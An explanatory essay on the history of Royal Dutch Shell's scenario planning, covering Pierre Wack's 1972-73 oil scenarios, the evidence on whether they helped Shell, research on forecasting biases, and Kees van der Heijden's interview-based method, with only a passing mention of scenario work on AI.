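# Shell's scenario planning and its use in thinking about the future of AI

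## How Shell replaced forecasts with scenarios

Scenario planning is a way to prepare an organisation for a future that nobody can predict. Planners write a few contrasting stories about how the outside world might develop, and managers work out what each would mean for their decisions. According to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), French government planners and the American military used forms of the method in the 1950s. Royal Dutch Shell, the Anglo-Dutch oil company, brought it into business around 1970, and much of the practice since then descends from Shell's. Groups that study the future of artificial intelligence now write scenarios too, some using Shell's approach and others using quite different ones.

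A scenario, in Shell's sense, is an internally consistent story of how the world outside an organisation might develop. It is meant to be plausible and is normally one of a set. A forecast states what somebody expects to happen, whether as a single figure, a range or a probability. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) warns against confusing the two by running one forecast several times with different inputs, say with oil at $20 a barrel and then at $40. A scenario, as the paper describes it, has to trace the chain of events and decisions that would lead to an outcome.

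### The case against forecasts

The classic argument for scenarios comes from Pierre Wack, a French economist who directed the business environment division of Shell's planning department from 1971 to 1981. After retiring, he set out the method in two articles for the *Harvard Business Review*. In the first, *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), Wack argues that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually quite accurate. Forecasters mostly assume that tomorrow will resemble today. It mostly does, so managers learn to rely on them. When the world then changes, the forecast misses it, and the company is left committed to a strategy for conditions that no longer exist.

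Average accuracy is the wrong test of forecasts because it can hide errors in the years when an error is ruinous, and Wack thought the errors fell in those years. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

Wack's other example shows that forecasting a range instead of a single figure can also fail. In 1978 a large, well-regarded oil company published a range for world oil demand, and by 1984 actual demand was far outside it. Wack concluded that better forecasting techniques would not help, and that planners should accept uncertainty and build it into their reasoning. Two examples can't establish such a general conclusion, and Wack himself went on to treat a good part of the future as knowable.

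### From the planning machine to Wack and Newland

Shell was disappointed with its own forecasting system, the Unified Planning Machinery, which it introduced in 1965. The system was computer-driven and spanned the whole business, from the oil in the ground to the petrol station. Its plans covered six years, the first in detail and the next five in outline. This was a short horizon for an oil company, because Wack estimated that a new facility typically took five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off.

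*Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) recounts that in the same year, a Shell planning manager named Jimmy Davidson asked the company veteran Ted Newland to start an activity called Long-Term Studies. Newland remembered being put in a small cubicle on the eighteenth floor in London and told to think about the future, with little idea of what anyone wanted. He began with a report on the year 2000. Wack describes a study of the year 2000, presumably the same one, which concluded that the industry's expansion could not simply continue and that control of the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers.

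Shell then had a dozen of its largest companies and business sectors look fifteen years ahead, an exercise it called Horizon Year Planning. They largely agreed that spare capacity to produce crude oil was about to disappear, that the Persian Gulf would have to supply whatever the rest of the world could not, and that the Gulf states would not let their output rise enough to meet demand. The exercise therefore produced most of the substance of Shell's famous scenarios before Shell wrote them.

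The scenario form came largely from Herman Kahn, an American defence analyst. At the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, Kahn had told brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Art Kleiner's *The man who saw the future* (2003), in strategy+business, credits the Hollywood writer Leo Rosten with suggesting the name "scenarios" for them. Kahn later founded the Hudson Institute and sold the approach to corporations. Jenny Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), which draws on Shell's archives, reports that Wack and Newland attended a Hudson exercise in 1967 that looked ahead to the year 2000. It produced two scenarios, a "standard" world of free trade and growth and a "world of internal contradictions" full of protectionism and government intervention. Shell also paid to take part in a large study of the corporate environment that Hudson began in December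 1969, according to Fosbrook's *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017).

Shell's planners borrowed selectively from earlier scenario work. According to Kleiner, Kahn's method had grown by the mid-1960s to include dozens of possible futures, many of them computer-generated. American practitioners also tended to give each outcome a probability, while a parallel French school wrote about the future that ought to happen. Wilkinson and Kupers write that Newland and Wack knew both traditions and avoided them, asking only that a scenario be plausible.

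Newland and a colleague, Henk Alkema, sent Shell's senior executives a first set of oil-price scenarios by the middle of 1971. Around then Davidson brought Wack to London from Shell Française, the group's French company, to get those executives to pay attention. Later accounts exaggerate Wack's role by giving him nearly all the credit. Kleiner reports that when Newland and Wack began working together, they already agreed that change in the Arab world was about to end the arrangement that had let Western companies dominate oil for twenty-five years. They also agreed that everybody in the industry knew this and nobody was ready to act on it.

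### Rain on the Ganges

Wack's central idea is the predetermined element, something that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. He gives the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper basin of the Ganges. Within two days the flood will reach Rishikesh, in the foothills of the Himalayas. It will reach Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. Somebody in Benares who knows about the rain therefore has about a week's warning.

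Wack distinguished these predetermined elements from critical uncertainties, the factors that matter greatly to a decision and whose outcome nobody can know in advance. Any real situation contains both, but he thought there were seldom enough predetermined elements to justify a single forecast. Identifying them also helps planners see which uncertainties are real, according to a summary of research on Wack's papers by Futurescreening (2015), because several things that look open turn out to be impossible given what is already settled.

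This makes Wack's position less agnostic than his attack on forecasting suggests, since calling something predetermined means forecasting it with great confidence. He knew the risk, and warned that studies of the future go wrong more often through poor observation than through poor reasoning. But the river example makes the method look a little more reliable than it was. Gravity carries the water to Benares, whereas the consequences in the oil business depended on governments' decisions. To call those decisions predetermined, a planner had to show that the governments had hardly any choice.

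### Two sets that led nowhere

Wack first tried scenarios while at Shell Française. Two things about the French market were plainly uncertain: how much natural gas, the only fuel able to compete with oil, would be available, and whether France would keep oil regulations that favoured national companies and held down Shell's market share or have to liberalise them under European rules. Combining two outcomes for each gave four scenarios, an early example of the two-by-two matrix that consultants later made standard. Wack labels his diagram of the scenarios 1970, but Thomas Chermack, in *Exploring the Use of Scenarios*, dates the exercise to 1968 and adds that no notes survive to show why Wack chose those two variables.

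The planners soon found that describing all four futures as fully as an ordinary plan would nearly quadruple their work. Worse, each box in the matrix implied an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted and the matrix provided no basis for choosing among them.

Much the same happened in London with the 1971 scenarios, which Shell produced as an experiment while the old planning system kept running. Scenario I was "surprise-free" and copied almost entirely from the existing plans. In Scenario II, the governments of the oil-producing countries tripled their tax take when the Tehran price agreement was renegotiated in 1975, which hurt economic growth and oil demand. Scenario III had half the growth rate of Scenario I, along with economic nationalism and protective tariffs. In Scenario IV, coal and nuclear power took business from oil. The scenarios covered a wide range and each was internally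 consistent, but Shell's top managers had no idea what to do with them. Wack gives the typical reaction of managements at this stage as "So what! What do I do with scenarios?"

Wack had good reason to reject the conclusion planners often draw from that answer, that managers can't bear uncertainty. Shell's managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling for oil that might not be there. But in exploration they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock structures and familiar ways of spreading the risk. These gave them a structure for judging the uncertainty, which the 1971 scenarios had not provided.

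Wack called such sets first-generation or exploratory scenarios. They map the uncertainties and help planners ask better questions, but nobody can base a decision on them. Planners build the second generation, decision scenarios, around the concerns of decision-makers in order to change what they assume. He did not think planners could skip the first stage, because his team had learned where to look for predetermined elements by working through the exploratory set.

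### The scenarios of September 1972

The team started over by looking at the countries that produced oil, the countries that consumed it, and the companies in between. They asked what each producing country would do in its own interest.

Iran's reserves would grow for about five years, while companies found oil faster than they pumped it, and then shrink. In all the 1971 scenarios, the number of years its reserves would last fell steeply. A government in that position would stop pushing companies to pump more oil and start pushing for higher prices, and might well cut production. Wack's team did not see this as hostility to the West. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," he writes.

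Saudi Arabia also had a reason to limit production, though a different one. By the oil companies' logic, it would produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985. But in all but the low-growth scenario, production would bring in more money than the government could usefully spend, and money in the bank loses value to inflation, unlike oil in the ground. The Saudi oil minister, Sheikh Yamani, made this argument publicly in February 1972.

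The planners then sorted the main exporters by the size of their reserves and by their "absorptive capacity", meaning how much oil revenue they could spend productively at home. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi had ample reserves but few ways to spend the revenue. Indonesia, Algeria and Venezuela had many uses for the money but limited reserves. Libya and Qatar were limited in both. Wack concluded that no country had both ample reserves and an ample capacity to spend, so none had both the means and the motive to pump as much oil as the West wanted. If Indonesia had owned Saudi Arabia's reserves, the surprise-free future might have come about. This grid looks like the French one, but the planners used it to classify facts about the present, and it did not produce scenarios by itself.

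Demand for imported oil was also rising. American oil output had peaked, and natural gas output, held back by a regulated price, levelled off in 1972. Expectations of nuclear power had discouraged investment in coal, but nuclear stations were not coming into operation fast enough. American energy use was growing by only 3% or 4% a year, but imported oil had to meet most of the increase. Japan's economy was growing by 11% or 12% a year and its oil demand by about 20%.

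In September 1972 Wack gave top management a three-hour presentation of the results. Shell's commemorative booklet describes six scenarios drawn as a river that forks into two streams, each of which divides into three.

| Scenario | What happens | How Wack's team judged it |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Oil supply is disrupted around 1975; private enterprise deals with it | The A family was the most likely outcome |
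| A2 | The same disruption; governments step in | As above |
| A3 | The same disruption; nobody solves it, and an energy crisis follows | As above |
| B1 | Some ten years of low growth keep demand within supply | Implausible: a boom was starting, and voters would not accept the unemployment |
| B2 | Producers and consumers make concessions and the world muddles through | Artificial, kept because the worst does not always happen |
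| B3 | Supply is high enough to avoid any major change | Needs three miracles |

The A family of scenarios reflected what the planners believed. In these scenarios, most producers reached the technical limit of their capacity by 1976, others declined to pump more, and prices rose substantially by the end of 1975. The three versions differed only in who responded and how.

The B family of scenarios instead set out the optimistic view that Shell's managers worked by, which Wack sums up as drilling, building refineries, ordering tankers and expanding markets. Telling the managers they were wrong would have achieved little, so the planners spelled out what each of these scenarios would require.

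The first miracle in B3 was geological. Meeting the demand forecast for 1985 would take 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa and 6 million from Alaska and Canada. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the reserves it would need, and thought it very unlikely that all would do so together. Wack gives no joint figure, but if the provinces' chances were independent, the chance that three would all succeed would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. For five provinces it would be about 0.24%. Assuming independence may be too pessimistic, since a better drilling technique could improve the odds everywhere at once. Even so, the joint chance cannot exceed the 30% chance for a single province.

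The second miracle was political. All the major producers, including those with no use for the money, would have to run down their reserves to suit their customers. The third was luck. Demand would take up all the world's capacity and leave nothing spare, so there could be no war in the region, no natural disaster and no unusual peak in demand. A manager who still believed in business as usual now had to believe all of this too. The team declined to put probabilities on its scenarios, but it used the 30% figure to discredit a scenario it didn't believe. That figure was hard to dismiss because it came from Shell's own explorers.

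### A third of the decision centres

The presentation got management's attention, which Wack attributed mainly to the B family undermining assumptions that many of his listeners relied on. Management extended scenario planning to the central offices and the larger operating companies, and asked the main refining and marketing companies to test their strategies against two of the A scenarios, with B2 as a check. It also decided to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries informally.

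Andersson argues that Shell used scenarios to influence outsiders as well as to educate its own staff, and those warnings fit that reading. The producers' cartel OPEC and the environmental movement were both contesting the oil companies' right to speak for the world's oil interests at the time. Newland was open about using scenarios to persuade people inside the company: "you are trying to manipulate people into being open-minded."

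The scenarios mostly failed to persuade people inside Shell. Over the following months, Wack found that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios and preparing for the A family. He doesn't explain how he arrived at that fraction, so it is best read as an insider's estimate. There is some reason to trust it, because it reflects poorly on his own work.

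Wack's explanation was that managers decide from a mental model of the world, which he called their "microcosm", and consider only the options that make sense within it. Companies have such models too. During a sabbatical in Japan, Wack had noticed that Nippon Steel and the French steelmaker Usinor saw the steel market differently, and that each behaved rationally given what it saw. If this is right, a report can be correct, well argued and politely received and still change nothing, because its readers keep choosing among the same options. Wack described this as water on a stone. Until then, his team had tried to write scenarios that later events would not make embarrassing. Now they aimed to change decision makers' mental models, and the document was only a means of doing so.

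The diagnosis is persuasive, but there is little evidence for it. Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art of re-perceiving*, points to a lack of later empirical work on Wack's contribution. Burt's own findings contrast with Wack's explanation. Burt found that people came to a new understanding of past events, whose significance they had missed, by talking together while they built scenarios.

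### The redesign of 1973

The scenarios of 1973 resembled the A family on the surface. The main change was that the planners now regarded the disruption itself as predetermined and made it their surprise-free scenario. They were still unsure of its date, the size of the price rise and how the various players would react. Wack compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water round the bend, and the scenarios were called "the Rapids".

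The planners replaced the B family with two "phantom" scenarios, so called because they considered them illusions. One delayed the disruption by five years, the time needed to bring a facility into service, and the other by fifteen, the time needed to pay it off. Managers could use them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that came late. This was a shrewd concession to the optimists because it shifted the argument from whether the planners were right to what Shell would lose if they were wrong. Wack's team thought the delay could really happen only if another Middle East's worth of oil was discovered in a country able to spend the revenue, or if the consuming countries seized the producers.

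The planners also tailored the message to each audience. They told the managers who found and produced oil that they were about to lose most of their concessions. They told refiners and marketers that their business would become a low-growth industry, in which a year or two of rising demand would no longer make up for investing too early. For the national companies, the planners described two types of government response, one relying on markets and one on state intervention, and expected each country to combine them differently. Because nobody knew when the shock would come, the planners simulated it before, during and after a downturn in the business cycle.

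Shell recommended scenario planning throughout the group that year and phased out the Unified Planning Machinery. In October Arab producers imposed their oil embargo. Wack writes that the new scenarios had addressed managers' deepest concerns, and that events convinced any who still doubted. His account does not show how much each factor contributed to managers' acceptance of scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers write of a "mythology" around Shell's anticipation of the oil crisis.

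### Wack's rules of design

Wack later thought even the 1972 set was clumsy because it had far too many scenarios (six) and none had a proper name to convey what drove it. His second article, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids* (1985), discusses scenario design and opens with a futurist presenting six scenarios of his own. Wack told him they were beautifully written but, when pressed, said they were impenetrable and that managers would not know what to do with them.

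In a 1980s lecture summarised in Mechanical Dolphin's *This is Wack*, Wack advised planners to include the future that management already expects, so that nobody feels attacked, and then to show how fragile that future is. He also advised them to spend most of the time they had with executives on the forces behind the scenarios. His papers add, according to Futurescreening's summary, that planners should never change one variable alone, because in the real world others always change with it, and that scenarios must lead to options a manager could choose. Shell kept experimenting with the number of scenarios. By the mid-1970s its planners commonly wrote three, but managers tended to take the middle one as the best guess, and from 1989 two became the norm.

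Wack explained the step from scenarios to options less than any other. A diagram towards the end of his second article shows global scenarios, a company's competitive position and its strategic vision all feeding into the creation of options. Chermack calls the two paragraphs that accompany it "entirely unsatisfactory". According to Kleiner, Wack had concluded by the time he left Shell that scenarios alone were not nearly effective enough at changing managers' mental maps. He spent his last year there travelling the world looking for what was missing, and returned with a single cryptic diagram labelled "the gentle art of reperceiving". Shell based a set of workshops on it, but they did not catch on.

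## Whether the scenarios helped Shell

The evidence that Shell foresaw the 1973 oil crisis is fairly good. The evidence that it acted on this foresight is mixed, and there is hardly any evidence that doing so put it ahead of its competitors. The familiar success story includes all three claims. In Kleiner's version, published in *strategy+business*, Shell's planners warned that oil could rise from $2 a barrel to as much as $10, and the company became more frugal. *Forbes* had called Shell the "Ugly Sister" for its weak finances in the late 1960s, but Shell went on to become one of the industry's two leaders, with Exxon.

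### The price and the date

The planners' own writing from the time is the best evidence of what they foresaw. Michael Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, goes through Shell's internal scenario books one by one. Jefferson, who became the company's chief economist in January 1974, often disagreed with Wack, but he quotes the books by page. In January 1971 Shell's planners could not imagine oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or above $3.50 by 1985. The January 1973 book contained the scenarios that Wack had presented the previous September. Its highest price was $6.15, in the "Energy Crisis" scenario.

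How close that came depends on the price used for comparison. The CIA's *International Oil Developments* (1974) gives two prices for Saudi light crude, the benchmark for Gulf oil. The posted price is the one governments used to calculate tax, and the sales price is the CIA's estimate of what buyers paid.

| Date | Posted price, dollars a barrel | Estimated sales price, dollars a barrel |
|---|---|---|
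| 1 January 1973 | 2.59 | 2.12 |
| 1 October 1973 | 3.01 | 2.37 |
| 1 November 1973 | 5.18 | 3.68 |
| 1 January 1974 | 11.65 | 7.61 |

Jefferson doesn't specify which kind of price the $6.15 was. If it was a sales price, Shell's most extreme scenario was about a fifth too low and captured nearly three-quarters of the year's rise. If it was a posted price, it was only a little over half the real figure. Either way, the actual price was above the planners' range. Wack later criticized another company's 1978 forecast of oil demand because the outcome fell outside its range.

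Kleiner's figure of $10 may come from conversations at Shell. Jefferson recalls that before he joined the firm, he gave Sir David Barran, the chairman of Shell's British parent company, a best guess of $10 to $12. He could be misremembering in his own favor, but people at Shell may well have talked about higher prices than the planners printed.

The planners expected the disruption in 1975, but it came in October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. A manager who started preparing on the day of Wack's presentation therefore had thirteen months, instead of the two or three years the scenarios implied. This error in timing was serious because the oil industry has long lead times.

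The planners did better on the causes. Resources' *Forty Years Later an Oil Crisis Retrospective* distinguishes the Arab embargo, which it calls largely symbolic, from the decision by OPEC's members to raise prices. Prices were already rising before either event. The average price of American oil imports rose 23% between January and September 1973 (Chicago Fed, 1986).

When the Gulf producers met that December, the Shah of Iran wanted to add $5.50 a barrel, while Saudi Arabia's Yamani reportedly suggested $1.25. Iran behaved as Wack's team had expected. The CIA noted that Saudi Arabia had been unable to spend or effectively invest the $5.5 billion it earned in 1973, a problem the planners had also foreseen.

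Other oil companies also saw trouble coming. Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* mentions a 1967 study in which BP foresaw OPEC constraining supply. Turnbull's *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (2022) uses British archives to show that BP and other oil companies warned governments before the crisis. Shell's planners understood the oil market much better than the British civil servants who expected prices to fall, but it is hard to show that they understood it better than other oil companies did.

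### The May report and the naming of the Rapids

Shell's best-timed warning was a 38-page report from May 1973, *The Impact on the World Economy of Developments in the Market for Oil*, known inside the company as the "Pink Book". Jefferson says a planner named Guy Jillings wrote most of it. The report presented a single scenario, which the planners called "a threat to the well-being and progress of the industrialised world". They admitted that the scenario rested on an extreme assumption, but urged governments to attend to energy policy at once.

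According to Turnbull, the planners expected world oil demand to double by 1985. They wanted consuming countries to show producers that they had alternatives, and thought that cutting energy waste could reduce imports the most in the short term. So five months before the embargo, the planners told governments about one danger instead of presenting a set of contrasting stories. This was closer to an ordinary warning than to scenario planning as Wack described it.

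It is less clear when Shell began to speak of "the Rapids". Wack uses the name for the scenarios of 1973, which he places before the embargo. Jefferson says that his colleague Gareth Price thought of the term and that the scenario book of October 1974 introduced it. Kleiner says Wack coined it in 1975, and Andersson says the planners started work on the Rapids scenarios in 1971. Jefferson's date for the name seems the safest because he ties it to a particular book.

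Shell could still have written the scenarios before it named them. Wilkinson and Kupers record two scenarios about an energy shortage that Shell issued nine months after the January 1973 set, which would be around the time the embargo began. The same article also puts the embargo "mere months" after that year's scenarios. The dates matter because Wack's canoeist was supposed to hear the rapids before reaching them, and if Shell adopted the image in 1974, the embargo had already begun. If the redesigned scenarios came out in autumn 1973, the case that they had prepared managers before October is also weaker.

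### What Shell did with the warnings

Wack himself estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025) write in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that Shell ignored its first scenarios because a small group of central planners in London had not involved enough top leaders.

The clearest case of Shell acting on a scenario turned out badly. Jefferson writes that the thinking behind the 1971 coal and nuclear scenario led Shell in 1973 to buy half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. Jimmy Davidson, the head of planning, also recalled that the work of Newland and his colleagues had "resulted directly" in Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the Gulf reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought Shell out in 1981.

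The reactor investment is hard to reconcile with two other accounts. Wack wrote that managers could take no action from the 1971 scenarios, yet they seem to have made this expensive investment partly because of them. Kleiner suggests that Shell might have avoided some costly failed investments of the 1970s and 1980s by listening to its scenarios, but listening to them contributed to the reactor's failure. A plausible scenario can still encourage a bad bet, especially if managers treat it as a forecast.

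Jefferson says that scenarios influenced Shell's refining and chemicals businesses mainly by reducing "ill-founded optimism" about heavy investment. In 1975 the chemicals planners were considering a major expansion because demand seemed to be recovering. He says the medium-term scenarios helped him persuade them that customers were only rebuilding their stocks. In 1981 he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to talk the European refining planners out of another expansion. These are one participant's recollections, but unlike most of the praise for Shell's scenarios, they describe particular decisions.

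According to Wack, the planners also argued for leaving more decisions to the national companies, because each country would respond to the oil shock differently. Shell decentralised further, and Wack thought this helped it adjust faster. But Shell was already more decentralised than the other large oil companies, so the scenarios may have strengthened an existing tendency.

Later scenarios had a mixed reception. Wilkinson and Kupers report that top management largely ignored the 1980s scenarios. Some people told them that the planners had failed to listen to executives' concerns, and others that the scenarios focused on the big picture and neglected energy and Shell itself. From 1988 Kees van der Heijden, the new head of scenarios, responded by interviewing Shell's leaders at length.

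People who were there also disagree about how good the later warnings were. Kleiner credits the planners with alerting Shell's directors to the second oil shock, in 1979. Jefferson says that he had a hunch in 1976 that the Shah would fall, and that only one colleague on the scenario team supported him. Kleiner lists the fall of the Soviet Union as one of the events foreseen, but Schoemaker and Phadnis say that Shell, like many other organisations, failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall.

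### Shell and its rivals

The most specific claim of a commercial advantage appears in the introduction to Wack's first article. After the Iran-Iraq war broke out, other oil companies stockpiled oil, while Shell sold its surplus in 1981, before the glut arrived and prices collapsed. Scenarios are supposed to help companies make decisions like this, but the introduction gives no figures for what Shell gained and no evidence that the scenarios caused the sale.

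Wilkinson and Kupers cite that article and still conclude that there are "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies. Their conclusion is worth taking seriously because Wilkinson had worked on Shell's scenario team, Kupers had been a Shell executive, and they had interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario operation. They do think scenarios written for a particular project or investment improved decisions directly, but the global scenarios, in their view, helped "only indirectly".

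Shell's rise from Ugly Sister to industry leader does not settle whether the scenarios helped. Andersson notes that high prices brought all the big oil companies spectacular profits, so a good decade for Shell is weak evidence of good planning. Kleiner's two winners also shared a major find, the Brent oil field, which Shell and Esso, an Exxon company, discovered in 1971. Turnbull traces Shell's part in the discovery partly to investments that followed Newland's early warnings, but those began in 1967, before Shell had a scenario programme.

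Shell's planners defended scenarios as a way to prepare managers to recognise a change sooner and respond to it better. When oil prices soared and colleagues congratulated the planners on getting it right, one recalled, they replied, "We're not forecasters. We're your 'personal trainers.'" The directors had considered something like the crisis before it happened, and this may well have helped.

But accepting the answer means dropping the first claim in the success story, and the other two remain unproven. If the scenarios trained Shell's managers, those managers should have responded faster and better than managers at Exxon or BP. Nobody in this debate has made that comparison.

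### Scenarios as persuasion

Andersson argues, based on Wack's papers in Oxford, that the scenarios were also meant to influence people outside the company. If so, their accuracy is only one part of judging whether they helped Shell. She finds that from 1967 onwards the scenarios kept contrasting a harmonious world of markets with a chaotic one dominated by governments. One lesson the planners drew from the 1967 exercise was that scenarios could help Shell "cultivate good relations with governments". In 1979 they recommended that Shell involve local people early in large industrial projects so that their fears and protests would subside.

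Wilkinson and Kupers also report that Shell used scenarios outside the company, but describe these uses more kindly. Shell wrote scenarios for state oil companies in Brunei, Kuwait, Nigeria and Oman, and found that they helped it gain access. A reader of a published Shell scenario therefore has reason to ask why the company chose those futures. Still, the planners were not all promoting the same future. Jefferson recalls that Wack and Newland took the prosperous "New Belle Epoque" scenario of 1974 seriously, while most of the team thought it too optimistic.

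Turnbull traces how the scenarios reached the British government. In the autumn of 1971 Barran warned the prime minister, Edward Heath, of a major energy crisis, supposedly ten to twenty-five years away. Victor Rothschild, who had recently retired as Shell's research director, ran Heath's think tank, the Central Policy Review Staff, which employed several people from the oil companies. In May 1973 the think tank produced three scenarios of its own, in which oil rose from $2.20 a barrel to $3.75, $6 or $9. The highest price was well above the highest in Shell's January book, and the range included the sales price that the CIA estimated in January 1974.

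Rothschild told ministers that prices might quadruple, but the trade department still expected them to fall. The think tank also asked Ian Read, on loan from Shell, to study energy conservation. A Treasury economist objected that letting energy prices rise would upset the government's budgeting, and the work was stalling when the embargo began. In December Davidson came to Whitehall to present Shell's remedies. He remembered that the head of the civil service slept through most of the talk, and that he got the warning across only over lunch.

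These archives support Turnbull's view, based on evidence in Wack's papers, that the forecasts influenced Shell. Fosbrook doubts that Wack's scenarios really affected the company's operating strategy and sees them more as a product of business-school teaching than of business history. Turnbull accepts much of this criticism, including that Wack's reputation was partly built afterwards.

The evidence of the scenarios' influence is stronger for government than for Shell's operations. Turnbull names the people who brought Shell's ideas into Whitehall and the reports in which those ideas appeared. Shell's moves into nuclear power and coal owed more to Newland's early studies and the 1971 scenarios than to the 1972 scenarios, Wack's best-known work, so Fosbrook's doubt about the 1972 set is still reasonable. But the ideas that reached governments did not necessarily prepare them for events. Wack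 himself concluded from his talks with governments that they would react only after the fact.

### Tests outside Shell

One company's history can't show whether scenarios improve decisions, because nobody can know how Shell would have handled 1973 without them. Scenarios might even make judgement worse. Adding detail to a story can't make it more likely to come true, but people often find the detailed version more believable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who named this error the conjunction fallacy, found it even among professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that Washington and Moscow would break off relations for any reason. Another group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break.

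The arithmetic applies to Shell's scenarios. Suppose there was a 60% chance of an oil disruption by 1975, and a 50% chance that, if it came, neither companies nor governments would solve it. The full "Energy Crisis" story would then have a probability of 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, half that of the disruption alone. Wack's team used this reasoning to ridicule the scenario that needed three miracles, but did not apply it to its own favoured scenarios. In the team's defence, the three A scenarios covered different responses to one disruption, so together they were more likely than any one of them.

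Shell did not attach probabilities to its scenarios. This avoids giving a wrong number, but a manager may still privately think the most vivid scenario is the most likely.

A related error can arise when people consider several futures in turn. *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of experts' predictions, warns that open-minded experts can become confused and give the alternatives probabilities that add up to more than one, according to CXO Advisory's summary. A manager who gives each of three incompatible futures a 50% chance has made this mistake, and may pay to prepare for all of them.

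Yet Tetlock's experts also had the weakness that scenarios are meant to correct. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they almost always calculated the odds as if their own view of the world were correct, and few allowed for other views without being prompted. Scenarios make people spend time thinking from a view they don't hold, so they could plausibly reduce this error while encouraging the other one.

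A later forecasting tournament offers some hope that training can help with both. Its organisers trained participants in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development, for less than an hour a year. Most attempts to train people out of their biases have little evidence behind them, but Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls this one a rare exception. However, the scenario training taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100%, which Shell's planners never asked of managers, so its success would not show that scenarios work without probabilities.

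There is more direct evidence that scenarios change what experts recommend. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe senior transport experts who strongly favoured building large freight projects immediately. After considering four long-term scenarios, they preferred more flexible approaches, such as setting aside money for particular regions and building some big projects in stages. Wack wanted scenarios to change people's minds in this way. Whether the new recommendations were better depends on future freight demand, since flexibility costs money and delay is a mistake if the demand arrives.

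Organisations may also produce scenarios without using them. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by Wade and colleagues of 24 large Australian companies in six sectors exposed to climate change. Most gave little detail about how they built their climate scenarios or how these informed strategy, and only some showed concrete changes in investment, business models or risk management. Wade and colleagues call the common approach "box-ticking". The study relied on public reports, so it could have missed decisions that companies kept private. The companies were writing scenarios largely for disclosure, whereas Wack's method depends on managers wanting help with a decision.

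The same special issue includes a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center by González and Heracleous, one of whom had spent more than thirty years at NASA. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre became an "integrator", linking NASA with commercial and foreign partners. Many of the centre's leaders believed that commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 the leaders rejected the scenarios and wrote alternatives closer to what they already assumed.

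The integrator idea survived anyway, and over time the centre formed alliances with industry and created the post of chief technologist. Its staff also adopted the scenarios' vocabulary. González and Heracleous credit the scenario process with starting this change. But commercial spaceflight also became a reality in those years, and would have put pressure on the centre's leaders even without the scenarios.

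## How the method became a workshop procedure and reached AI

The leaders of the Johnson Space Center rejected scenarios that others had written for them. At Shell, Kees van der Heijden tried to avoid this by starting with the people who would use the scenarios.

### Interviews before scenarios

Van der Heijden wanted planners to interview decision makers at length before writing scenarios. In *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*, he advises interviewers to let the manager choose where the conversation goes. Interviewers often begin by asking which three questions the manager would put to an oracle. They listen for subjects that make the manager feel insecure, puzzled or worried, and the planners build the scenarios around these. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, Van der Heijden's successor at Shell, Joseph Jaworski, spent six months on more than 100 such interviews, each lasting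 three or four hours.

The reasoning behind this comes from the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied how far a little help from a teacher can take a child beyond its current understanding. Managers also have scattered observations that they sense are important but can't yet explain, and a good scenario connects these to what they already know. A scenario that stays within their knowledge teaches them nothing, and one that goes too far beyond it reads like science fiction. Van der Heijden concludes that scenarios written for one organisation are rarely much use to another.

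Ronald Bradfield, who worked as van der Heijden's assistant, found that interviews also reveal what managers are not thinking about. In *Professor Kees van der Heijden*, Bradfield (2021) describes a port and cargo company whose managers never mentioned 3D printing, although the world's first 3D-printed building stood less than three miles from their office. His team gave 3D printing a key role in one scenario. On another project, in Singapore, the interviews exposed so much friction among the senior managers that he and the chief executive agreed to put off the scenarios until the managers had resolved it.

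### The strategic conversation

Van der Heijden thought of strategy as a continuing "strategic conversation" and did not expect scenarios to produce a single correct strategy. This conversation takes place in corridors and over lunch as well as in formal meetings. Top managers have little control over the informal part, but it strongly affects what people believe. Scenarios with short, memorable names can become part of it. Shell encouraged this by requiring anyone who proposed a project to top management to evaluate its economics against the current scenarios, so they had to consult the scenario book every time.

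He also tried to answer the "So what?" that Wack had heard from Shell's managers. Van der Heijden writes that many scenario workshops still end with that question because they describe the outside world and leave the clients to work out the consequences. His remedy was to have managers draw a diagram of why their organisation succeeds, which he called its "business idea". The diagram is a loop in which the company does something that others can't easily copy, customers pay more for it than it costs, and the company spends the surplus on staying distinctive. The managers then ask whether the loop would keep working in each scenario.

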